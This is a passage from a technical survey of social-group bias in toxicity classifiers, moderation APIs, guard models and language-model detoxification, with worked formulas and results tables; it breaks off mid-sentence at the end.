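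As with group names, it makes more sense to judge a word by how it is used. "Idiot" is good evidence of toxicity in "you are an idiot" but poor evidence in "I felt like an idiot". To measure whether a classifier misuses the word, a developer needs harmless comments that contain it, and ideally versions of the same comments without it.

The problem of definition returned when Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first three steps to RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers train the chatbot to raise that score. For each question, the benchmark pairs an answer that people preferred with one they rejected. The analysis covered six kinds of question:

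| Kind of question | Pattern | Answers with the pattern tend to be | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A refusal, when the question asks for personal information | preferred | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | preferred | 25.5 |
| Maths | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | preferred | 22.7 |
| Staying on topic | More than 300 words | rejected | 6.4 |
| Factual accuracy | Section headings | preferred | 2.8 |
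| Several equally good answers | Much longer than the question | rejected | 2.0 |

The sixth kind, following precise instructions, produced no significant patterns. The team didn't run a reward model on the benchmark's data, so these findings describe only the data. Some of the patterns may also be what the benchmark is meant to reward. Refusing to disclose someone's personal information is often right, so a reward model that prefers such refusals has not necessarily learned a shortcut. A preference for an opening phrase about working step by step would be harder to defend.

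### Training with the discovered rules

UNMASK's rules can sort the training comments into groups at no further cost. For each rule, Ravuru and Srivastava formed four groups, with and without the pattern and toxic or harmless, and drew equal numbers from each. They combined these samples and retrained the last layer on them. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over three training runs:

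| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| DFR | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| DFR, retraining the whole model | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Erasing the patterns from the vectors | 65.4% | 64.6% |

DFR added about 13 points for BERT and 16 for RoBERTa. Kirichenko and colleagues reported 70.1% using human group labels, so the automatic rules worked about as well. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

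RoBERTa handles HANS much better than BERT but started with a lower worst-group accuracy on CivilComments-WILDS. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that models with stronger pretraining may learn more associations about social groups. Two models are little evidence for this trend, and worst-group accuracy can also be low because a model fails to detect abusive comments.

The gain from DFR doesn't prove that it removed the classifier's reliance on identity. The team also balanced the comments by the ten single words most closely associated with toxicity, all of them insults that didn't name a group. BERT's worst-group accuracy still rose to 64.8%, nearly half of the full improvement. The result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, but it fits the worked example, in which a balanced sample makes the classifier more likely to flag any comment. That change alone would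 raise accuracy on BERT's worst group, which was toxic comments about Christians.

Checking which patterns BERT relies on made little difference either. DFR reached 71.8% with the nine rules that passed the stricter test and 70.7% with all ten. The standard deviations were 1.9 and 2.8 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Finding rules about identities seems to have mattered more than checking whether BERT relies on them.

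Including insults among the rules could also do harm. In the part of the sample balanced on that rule, half of the comments with words such as "idiot" are harmless, which trains the new layer to give insults less weight. The small loss of average accuracy suggests that the damage was limited, since the other rules' samples still contain ordinary insults. A developer could avoid the risk by reading the ten rules and deleting the one about insults before training.

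### Ranking, calibration and confident errors

Worst-group accuracy depends on a single threshold, so it can't show what happens to the scores themselves. Surana examined the scores in a single-author preprint from May 2026, comparing standard training, reweighting and Group DRO on DistilBERT. He used his own sample of Civil Comments rather than the WILDS version, with 160,000 comments for training and 20,000 for testing.

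With standard training, the overall AUC was 0.940, well above the eight groups' BPSN AUCs of 0.76 to 0.91, which reflect false alarms. Both other methods improved BPSN AUC for every group. The table shows the results for comments about white people, the group with the largest excess of errors under standard training:

| | Standard | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
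| BPSN AUC | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Extra errors at a threshold of 0.5, compared with comments naming no group | 19.9 points | 21.7 points | 20.5 points |
| Harmless comments scoring above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| Harmless comments scoring above 0.99 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |

Reweighting gave the fairest classifier by BPSN AUC. But a site that automatically removed comments scoring above 0.9 would wrongly remove about twenty times as many harmless comments about white people with this classifier as with one from standard training. Reweighting lowered the average score of these comments from 0.21 to 0.13 but pushed a minority of them almost to 1. An AUC can still improve because most comments moved in the right direction.

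The large weights may be one cause. Surana gave comments from rare groups weights of up to 50, which may have pushed the network's scores for the few examples in those groups close to 0 or 1. The score for "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" rose from 0.68 to 0.99. Some of the other errors are less clear-cut. A comment about "the Nazi scum in Charlottesville" is labeled harmless in the dataset, but many readers would call it abusive, even if they agreed with it.

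These percentages come from small samples. The test set has between 83 and 566 comments about each group. Only 129 are about gay people, so the 4.3% of harmless comments about them that scored above 0.99 after reweighting can't be more than five comments.

Calibration is the match between a classifier's stated probability and how often it is right. If a site treats a score of 0.85 as an 85% chance of toxicity, that should be true whichever group a comment names. Surana measured it by the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into 15 bins by their stated probability:

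ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average stated probability in bin b − share correct in bin b|

where n_b is the number of comments in bin b and n is the total. Under standard training, the ECE was 0.010 for comments that named no group and between 0.039 and 0.144 for the eight groups. He concludes that good overall calibration was hiding unfairness towards every group.

The small samples make this conclusion doubtful. Suppose a bin has four comments, each with a stated probability of 0.4, and the classifier is perfectly calibrated. The observed share can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so the gap is at least 0.10 and averages 0.21. The ECE adds up absolute gaps, which cannot cancel out, so chance raises it, especially in small groups.

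Chance error of this kind shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comments. Multiplying each group's ECE by that square root gives 0.9 to 1.5 for the eight groups and 1.3 for the 18,217 comments that name no group. The largest error, 0.144, is for the smallest group, the 83 comments about Jewish people. A classifier that was equally well calibrated for everyone could have produced much of this pattern. Calculating ECE on random sets of 83 comments that name no group would be a fair way to check this.

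The effect of reweighting is more convincing because the comparison uses the same test comments. Reweighting widened the gap in ECE between comments about white people and comments naming no group from 0.077 to 0.232, and the corresponding gap for Black people from 0.085 to 0.230. Group DRO removed the differences between groups, but only by making calibration poor for all of them, with an overall ECE of 0.134. Temperature scaling, a common remedy that divides every log-odds by the same number, helped none of the three models. It can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, so it can't correct a classifier that has come to flag too many comments.

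This was also a weak test of Group DRO. Even after Surana slowed the weight updates, comments that named no group kept 83% of the total weight, which left little for the groups the method is meant to help. His confidence intervals come from resampling the test comments, so they don't cover differences between training runs, which Baldini and colleagues found can be large.

### Leaving uncertain comments to moderators

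Many sites use a classifier only where it is confident and send the remaining comments to a person, which is called abstention. Surana measured confidence as the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the toxicity score, so a score of 0.5 is the least confident.

With standard training, abstention reduced the overall error rate from 5.35% when the classifier decided every comment to 2.41% when it passed the least certain 10% to moderators, and to 0.75% when it passed on 30%. Abstention also narrowed the gap between the error rate for comments about Muslims and the rate for comments naming no group, from 9.3 percentage points to 3.7. For comments about white people, the gap fell from 19.9 points to 11.4. It remained large because the classifier made many of these errors with high confidence and so did not pass them to moderators.

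With Group DRO, as the classifier passed more comments to moderators, its error rate on the rest rose. Surana attributes this to poor calibration, but poor calibration alone doesn't have this effect, because if every probability were too extreme but in the right order, the least certain comments would still contain the most errors. A general upward shift in the scores is a better explanation. It moves correctly accepted comments towards 0.5, so they go to moderators, and moves false alarms away from 0.5, so they stay with the classifier. A developer who plans to use abstention therefore needs to test it on the debiased classifier, for each group separately.

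### Fewer false alarms, more missed abuse

Under standard training, a harmless comment about white people outscored a toxic comment naming no group 22% of the time. Reweighting cut this to 12%, but it raised the chance that a toxic comment about white people scored below a harmless comment naming no group from 5% to 17%. This second change is a drop in BNSP AUC, which also fell for Christians, women and men under both reweighting and Group DRO.

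For example, suppose a classifier adds 1.69 to the log-odds of every comment that names a group, and debiasing removes this bonus. The predicted probability of toxicity drops from 0.65 to 0.26 for a harmless comment about the group, and from 0.75 to 0.36 for a veiled attack on it. At a threshold of 0.5, the site no longer flags the harmless comment, but it now misses the attack. The bonus had made up for the classifier's inability to recognise the attack from its wording.

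Ravuru and Srivastava found the same trade-off with product of experts, a method that adds a limited model's log-odds during training, much like the one Zhou and colleagues used for dialect. They compared UNMASK's rules with three simpler ways of finding patterns. With UNMASK's rules, BERT was up to 6.1 points more accurate on harmless comments about all eight identities, with the largest gains for Black and LGBTQ people, but up to 5.9 points less accurate on toxic comments about all eight. Average accuracy over the 16 groups was 77.6%, compared with 77.7% for standard training, so the method had mostly replaced errors on harmless comments with errors on toxic ones.

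This trade-off may be worthwhile where a site deletes comments automatically and users can report what the classifier misses, but it may not be on a forum whose members are frequent targets of abuse. To reduce both kinds of error, the classifier has to get better at telling toxic from harmless comments about the same group. Subgroup AUC measures this ability, and neither reweighting nor Group DRO changed it in Surana's experiment. More labelled comments about the group, or a model that better captures their meaning, would be more likely to help.

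The downside of debiasing remains unknown for Black, Muslim, Jewish and gay people, the groups with the lowest BPSN AUCs apart from white people. Surana could not reliably calculate BNSP AUC for these groups because the test set had fewer than 50 toxic comments about each. A developer can fix this by adding test comments about them from the rest of Civil Comments, which has nearly 11,000 about gay people alone.

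## Audits of moderation services and language-model moderators

Researchers trained most of the classifiers described so far for their own experiments. Many websites instead send comments to a company's moderation service and get back scores, but they can't see the model or its training data. Outside auditors can't see these either, so they have to infer the service's weaknesses from the scores it gives to texts they choose.

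### Five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five services this way between March and August 2024: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation API and Perspective API. Perspective used multilingual models based on BERT, and Google used a fine-tuned version of PaLM 2, a large language model. The other companies disclosed little about their models.

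The team sent more than five million queries, using texts from four datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit abuse. ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contain more implicit hate, which expresses contempt through stereotypes, irony or insinuation. Each service scores a text on several categories, such as insult or threat. The team chose the categories that best fitted each dataset and used the highest score among them. In the table, the first number is the percentage of harmless texts that the service flagged, and the second is the percentage of hateful or toxic texts that it missed.

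| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 7.2 / 51.9 | 12.9 / 25.1 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 39.1 / 35.5 | 50.3 / 22.4 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 16.4 / 63.9 | 32.0 / 42.0 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 5.6 / 33.2 | 9.0 / 53.4 |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 1.2 / 75.4 | 21.8 / 55.0 |

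OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33.2% on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. Half of the sample was toxic, so that miss rate and OpenAI's false-positive rate would give an accuracy of 80.6%, but the paper reports 70.3%, which fits a miss rate of about 54%. If so, every service except Google missed more than half of the toxic ToxiGen statements. Every service also flagged at least 41% of the harmless HateXplain posts.

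Some of these errors come from the threshold. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83 but its accuracy was only 61.6%, so its scores separated toxic from harmless statements much better than its decisions did. Its AUC was 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw itself published, and between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other datasets. A developer who relied on the Civil Comments results would overestimate how well the service works elsewhere.

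### Errors by group

False alarms were especially common for texts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people. Google had the highest false-alarm rates on ToxiGen, reaching 99% for some groups. It flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, only 200 of which were toxic, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

The choice of categories may explain part of this result. Google's service also scores texts for topics, and the paper lists "Religion & belief" and "Health" among the service's categories. If the team's selection included them, a harmless statement about religion or disability could have scored high because of its topic. This explanation fits Google's results, which were worst for Jewish, Muslim and disabled people.

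The services also missed hate against some groups more often than hate against others. Most of them often failed to detect hate against disabled people, and Microsoft's service had particular trouble with hate against Asian and Latino people. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that training data contain too few attacks on these groups. The paper compares groups largely by the pinned AUC. The error rates are more informative, because the pinned AUC can hide bias, which is why Jigsaw had mostly abandoned it.

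In a second experiment, the team swapped group names and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. They paired 34 terms with counterparts, such as "gay" with "straight" and "Muslim" with "Christian", and compared the scores on 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs from HateXplain. Averaged over the services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. The largest gaps involved terms for LGBTQIA+ people. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with "straight", which is enough to push many harmless comments over a threshold. Terms for Latino people often scored lower than terms for white people.

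OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test. Google's showed no large bias against Muslims, which the team found hard to reconcile with the service's many false alarms. The topic categories could explain this too, since a sentence about Christians is as much about religion as one about Muslims.

### Counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and hate without a group's name

The team then used SHAP to find which words contributed to the errors. SHAP hides different combinations of words, rescores the text each time, and credits each word with its average effect on the score. Suppose a service gives "gay wedding" a score of 0.6. The score is 0.5 with only "wedding" hidden, and 0.1 with only "gay" hidden or with both words hidden. Revealing "gay" raises the score by 0.4 if "wedding" is hidden and by 0.5 if it is visible, so "gay" gets a credit of 0.45. "Wedding" gets 0.05, and the two credits add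 up to the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.6.

Because SHAP needs many queries for each text, the team applied it only to texts from HateXplain and ToxiGen that the services had misjudged. Words such as "gay", "muslim" and "jews" contributed strongly to false alarms. For Google, 26 of the top 50 words named a group. In hateful texts that the services missed, words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the score.

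Two of the researchers also sorted a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses by type, with the SHAP credits as a guide. The table gives the percentage of each service's errors for the main types:

| Type of text | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | | | |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20 | 18 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Description of a hateful topic | 16 | 35 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
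| Counter-speech | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Reclaimed slur | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| *Misses* | | | | | |
| Implicit hate | 23 | 24 | 28 | 19 | 24 |
| Unfamiliar name for the group | 15 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| Hate in positive wording | 4 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

These figures show how a service's errors divide among types, not how often it misjudges each type. Perspective misjudged most reclaimed slurs in HateCheck, so its 0% for them here doesn't mean that it handles them well. The researchers were unsure about or disagreed with the dataset's label for 11% to 24% of the false alarms and 19% to 30% of the misses, so the services' true error rates may be somewhat lower than measured.

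Hartmann and colleagues see the two kinds of failure as linked. A service that treats slurs and group names as its main evidence of hate will flag people who quote an insult to condemn it or use a reclaimed slur among friends. It will also have little evidence when a writer attacks a group without naming it, as in a ToxiGen statement that ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin.

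The swaps and SHAP credits support the first half of this argument, at least for some groups. But Amazon, OpenAI and Perspective flagged only 1% to 7% of ToxiGen's harmless statements, which are about minority groups, so these services seldom flagged a statement just for mentioning a group. The second half has less support. Nearly all ToxiGen statements avoid slurs and swear words, so the services may have missed the toxic ones because those statements lacked openly hostile words, whether or not they named a group. A better test would compare scores for the same attack with and without the group's name.

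The experiments show that commercial services share the faults of research classifiers. They don't measure how many people lost comments as a result, which depends on how sites use the scores. Jigsaw advises against fully automatic moderation, but most of the other companies give little guidance on choosing a threshold.

### Language models that follow written rules

Many newer moderation systems are language models that receive moderation rules as text. A site can give the rules to a general-purpose model in a prompt or use a guard model, which a developer has fine-tuned to detect harmful prompts or responses. A guard model is therefore still a classifier trained on labelled examples, even when its prompt contains the rules.

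ShieldGemma, a guard model built on Google's Gemma 2, works much like a fine-tuned BERT. Its input contains a text and a written rule, and the score depends on how strongly the model favours "Yes" over "No" as the answer to whether the text breaks the rule. If z_yes and z_no are the model's values for the two words, the probability of a violation is

score = σ(z_yes − z_no)

where σ is the same function that turns BERT's log-odds into a score. A developer can rewrite the rule without retraining the model, but this leaves the model's weights, and any shortcuts in them, unchanged. A 2026 study traced errors of guard models to label associations in their training data.

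Reclaimed slurs are hard to moderate with written rules, because the same words can be friendly or hostile depending on who uses them. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested nine systems on 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the anti-gay f-word and the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, assuming that its author belonged to the community. By majority vote, about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed way, and the rest used it to disparage.

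Four of the nine systems were general-purpose language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a model trained on chatbot conversations, which the paper calls WildChat. Four were moderation systems: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. The ninth was Perspective API. Neither the general-purpose models nor the moderation systems were consistently better, although Chance and Chang had expected the general-purpose models to do better because fine-tuning for moderation might make a model less sensitive to context.

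They measured agreement with the community's labels by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of posts on which the system and the majority agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A system that called every post reclaimed would agree with the majority on 59% of posts, the same share expected by chance, so its kappa would be 0. Over all three slurs, the systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation exceeded 59% accuracy, and only after Chance and Chang changed the two systems' instructions.

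WildGuard flagged every post containing a reclaimed slur. Llama Guard 3 labelled almost all the posts it flagged as hate, which its rules define as content that demeans or dehumanises people for personal characteristics such as race. A friendly greeting between members of a group doesn't fit that definition, so the definition did not cause these errors.

The comparison is harder on the moderation systems than it may seem. Chance and Chang counted every flag as a judgment that the slur was derogatory, but neither Llama Guard 3 nor WildGuard was asked that question. Llama Guard 3 judges whether a text is unsafe, and WildGuard whether it is a harmful request to a chatbot. Chance and Chang also took Omni-Moderation's labels from a prompted set-up that writes text, although the service normally returns scores. The scores showed a similar problem, as many posts with reclaimed slurs were rated high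 for hate or harassment.

### Language reclaimed in Black communities

Agreement was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word. For the n-word, nearly every system had a negative kappa, and the best, Llama 3.1, reached only 0.04. With 100 posts, a kappa near zero has a standard error of about 0.1, so most of the systems probably performed at chance level rather than being systematically wrong. That is still a serious failure for Black users, because a reclaimed use of the word is little more likely to be accepted than a hostile one.

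The systems' written explanations differed in a similar way. When explaining reclaimed uses of the f-word, the models mentioned LGBTQ people without any hint in the prompt. For the n-word, they wrote vaguely about "communities" and hardly mentioned Black people unless the instructions described the slur as in-group language. Chance and Chang point out that the b-word's reclaimed use is widespread among dominant groups, and they see the results as consistent with AI systems that favour white people's language. They acknowledge that the audit can't establish the cause. Biased labels are one possible cause, since annotators often call harmless African American English offensive.

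### What changing the instructions achieved

The original prompt asked only whether a slur was reclaimed or derogatory. A longer prompt defined both terms and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the community the slur targets. With the longer prompt, F1 for detecting reclaimed use rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. Because the definitions and the assumption were added together, the experiment can't separate their effects. The assumption could matter more, because the annotators had also worked from it.

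The models that wrote explanations soon repeated the prompt's vocabulary. "Identity", "camaraderie" and "pride" became common in explanations of reclaimed use for all three slurs, while more specific observations, such as noting that a post used the b-word affectionately, became rarer. Chance and Chang conclude that the definitions changed how models justified their decisions more than how they made them.

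Adding a sentence to ShieldGemma's hate speech rule saying that reclaimed language is allowed raised its F1 from 0.45 to 0.64, but mostly made the model more lenient. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two drops were nearly equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. Leniency raises F1 on this task. A system that called every post reclaimed would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.74, higher than ShieldGemma's improved score.

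Chance and Chang ran Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard with only one set of instructions, and they describe both as impossible to steer. They argue that a site can correct a system only if it can inspect and change the system's rules. The four systems that improved support this view, but two others got worse, so access to the rules is not enough. A site would also need to test every rewritten rule on both reclaimed and hostile posts, or send such posts to moderators who know the community.

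### Fine-tuned encoders and large language models compared

Reclaimed slurs are an unusually difficult case, so a broader test gives a better idea of whether larger models make fewer errors. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, combined texts from five existing datasets and had six students label 11,498 of them for toxicity and the group each text concerned. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on most of these texts and tested them on 982 others. They prompted the large language models without fine-tuning them. The last column is estimated from precision, recall and the share of test texts that were toxic (47%).

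| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 23% |
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 21% |
| o4-mini | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 29% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 41% |
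| Perspective API | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 75% |

The much smaller encoders were slightly more accurate, mainly because they produced fewer false positives. But they had an advantage because their training examples came from the same annotators as the test labels. The prompted models may have applied a reasonable definition of toxicity that differed from the students'. Perspective's poor result is partly due to the team's threshold of 0.20, far below the 0.7 that many researchers use.

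Accuracy for individual target groups ranged from 41% to 100%, and no model performed evenly across them. Some groups had fewer than ten test texts, so chance explains part of this range. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. Models from different companies tended to be less accurate for the same groups, and GPT-4o's and Claude's accuracies across groups had a correlation of 0.89. A site therefore can't rely on a second language model to catch the first one's mistakes, although errors in the labels could also produce this pattern.

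Atil and colleagues found that telling a model which group a text concerned made no difference, and that step-by-step reasoning did not improve toxicity detection. Their study and Chance and Chang's used general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 perform. Neither greater size nor written rules removed the problem in the models tested, which sites have had good reason to consider as replacements for older classifiers.

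### The closure of Perspective API

Sites that use Perspective API will need a replacement by the end of 2026. Jigsaw says in the API's closure notice that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen and that it will not help users move to another service. The closure also affects researchers, many of whom used its scores to measure toxicity.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of Perspective, which Jigsaw launched in 2017 after a collaboration with Wikimedia. The service was free, eventually covered 18 languages, and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Of the 241 research papers reviewed, 83 compared Perspective with other classifiers, 50 used it to study online discussion, 61 used it to evaluate language models, and 29 used it to filter text for training them. The other 18 were critiques.

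Researchers could not always repeat measurements even while the service was running, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored *RealToxicityPrompts*, a collection of prompts for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. In another benchmark, rescoring changed the ranking of 37 language models. After the closure, nobody will be able to check whether a difference between two published results comes from the language models or from changes in Perspective.

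The problem is worse where researchers used Perspective's labels both to train a classifier and to test it. The classifier learns Perspective's false alarms on AAE, and the test then counts them as correct, just as a test against annotators' biased labels would. *Toxic Bias (2023)* warns of a similar risk in hate speech classifiers that take Perspective's scores as an input, because Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

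Shutting down Perspective won't remove errors that other models have already copied from it. But researchers who still have those models can test them on human-labeled texts, which would reveal errors that comparing them with Perspective's own scores could not.

To preserve a basis for comparison, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive lets researchers compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but it can't provide scores for anything a language model writes in future. The scores also need careful interpretation. Jigsaw normalised them as if half of all comments were toxic, so at best a score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 in such a balanced set. On a site where 8% of comments are toxic, as in Civil Comments, the same evidence implies a probability of only 17%:

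odds = (0.7/0.3) × (0.08/0.92) = 0.20, and 0.20/1.20 = 0.17

None of the obvious replacements solves all of these problems. Unitary's open classifiers were trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so they inherit its definition of toxicity. The name of OpenAI's moderation model always points to the latest version, so results could again change without notice. Downloadable guard models have fixed weights, but their scores depend on the prompt, so a study has to publish the exact rules as well as the model's version. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels for new evaluations where possible, and they have asked Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines. Without these, researchers can show that Perspective flags AAE too often but can't find out whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments caused it.

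## Language models detoxified with a toxicity classifier

Detoxification means trying to make a language model write less toxic text, and a toxicity classifier can guide this in several ways. Some researchers, for example, use Perspective API's scores to filter the text on which they train language models. If the classifier flags harmless text about gay people, the language model trains on less of that text and may become worse at writing or understanding it.

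### From a toxicity score to a choice of words

A developer can score every document in the training data for toxicity and delete those above a threshold before training starts. If the model already exists, the developer can continue its training on text that a classifier or human annotators judged harmless, in the hope that it will then generate less toxic text. Both methods change the model's weights, whereas steering changes only how words are selected during generation.

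A language model such as GPT-2 writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token v a score z(v), and turns these scores into probabilities. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, describe a common way to add a classifier's judgement:

new score(v) = z(v) + β × r(v)

P(v) = e^(new score(v)) / Σ e^(new score(u)), summed over the candidate tokens u

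Here r(v) is a second model's estimate of how harmless the text will be if v comes next, for example one minus a toxicity score, and β sets the steering strength. To save time, the program usually considers only the language model's most likely tokens.

Suppose a language model has written "My neighbour is" and gives "gay" and "tall" equal probability as the next word. The toxicity classifier predicts a toxicity of 0.28 after "gay" and 0.08 after "tall", because 28% of comments about gay people in Civil Comments are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. If β, the weight on toxicity, is 10, the odds against "gay" become e^(10 × 0.20), or about 7 to 1, and its probability falls from 50% to 12%. If β is 50, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran one such method with β from 10 to 500 in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*.

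Correct labels would not prevent this. The second model has to judge sentences before they are finished, so Troshin and colleagues train it on the beginnings of labelled comments. Each beginning gets the label of the whole comment, though shorter beginnings count for less in training. If annotators rightly label "Muslims should not be allowed to vote" toxic, the word "Muslims" also becomes a training example labelled toxic. The second model therefore learns to predict a comment's toxicity from how it begins, which is reasonable, but a high prediction is a poor reason to avoid the word "Muslims".

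### GPT-2 on harmless tweets

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four methods on a medium-sized GPT-2, using Civil Comments as the source of toxic and harmless examples:

- Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) continues GPT-2's training on the harmless comments.
- PPLM trains a small toxicity classifier on GPT-2's internal vectors. While GPT-2 writes, the program shifts those vectors in the direction that lowers the predicted toxicity.
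- GeDi combines GPT-2's probabilities with those of a smaller language model that has learned from harmless text.
- Output filtering has GPT-2 write ten continuations and keeps the one a classifier scores as least toxic.

They measured the damage by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text that somebody else wrote. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(token i | the tokens before it))

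A model that gave every token a probability of 0.05 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. Higher perplexity means worse prediction. Detoxification is meant to raise perplexity on toxic tweets, but a rise on harmless tweets is an unwanted side effect.

PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority groups. Perplexity also rose more on AAE tweets than on white-aligned ones. A difference in subject matter can't explain this, because the AAE tweets were equivalents of the white-aligned ones. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased the strength of GeDi, this ratio grew to almost 400. That setting is extreme, but the steering formula gives reason to expect this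 kind of growth, because it multiplies any difference in r by β before taking the exponential.

Xu and colleagues attribute the loss to the link between AAE and the toxic label, which partly reflects annotators who misread the dialect. Some of the loss may instead come from the change of source, since the methods learned from news comments but were tested on tweets. The researchers accept that this change probably raised perplexity, and AAE tweets may differ more from news comments than white-aligned tweets do. Training GPT-2 further on a random selection of the same comments, including toxic ones, would show how much of the gap comes from the source alone.

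The choice of tweets, by contrast, probably lowers the measured damage from detoxification. The team used Perspective to pick out harmless tweets, so tweets that Perspective wrongly flags tended to be left out. Detoxification probably damages those tweets most.

The team also asked crowd workers to compare the detoxified models' continuations of 50 AAE and 50 white-aligned tweets, each cut in half, with ordinary GPT-2's. All four methods reduced toxicity, but quality fell further for AAE prompts, especially in staying on topic, where workers preferred GeDi half as often as they did for white-aligned prompts. GeDi continued one AAE prompt with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". The ratings include output filtering, which perplexity can't assess because filtering leaves GPT-2's probabilities unchanged. Crowd workers who don't know AAE may be poor judges of its fluency, but they need less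 knowledge of the dialect to notice that a text has changed the subject.

### Filtering the training data of a larger model

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, filtered the data before training, which Xu's team had not tried. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, after removing documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest filter left 22% of the documents. They also tested PPLM and a filter on the models' output. This filter used a fine-tuned BERT to score up to four continuations, stopping at the first that scored below 0.01.

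The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt scored above 0.5 on Perspective:

| Model | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87% | 44% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 41% | 17% |
| BERT filter on finished text | 31% | 5% |
| Both filters | 8% | 1% |

The team measured how much detoxification worsened language modeling by using the loss per token, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, the loss rose by 0.17 on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 0.90 on the most toxic ones, equivalent to perplexity increases of about 19% and 146%. The filter therefore had the largest effect on the kind of text it was meant to target, but the model's overall loss was about as high as that of an unfiltered model less than a third of its size.

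On harmless texts, the loss depended on whom the text was about. The standard model's losses were almost equal on Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors (3.414 and 3.412), but after filtering, the loss was higher for actresses. The standard model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better than those about any other ethnic group, yet filtering increased their loss the most, creating a disadvantage that the standard model didn't have. The standard model already had a higher loss on AAE tweets (5.53) than on white-aligned ones (4.77), and filtering widened that gap.

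Even equal losses wouldn't prove that a filter is fair. Suppose a filter on finished text accepts every possible text with a probability of at least ε. The filtered model then gives each text at least ε times its original probability, so the loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by at most

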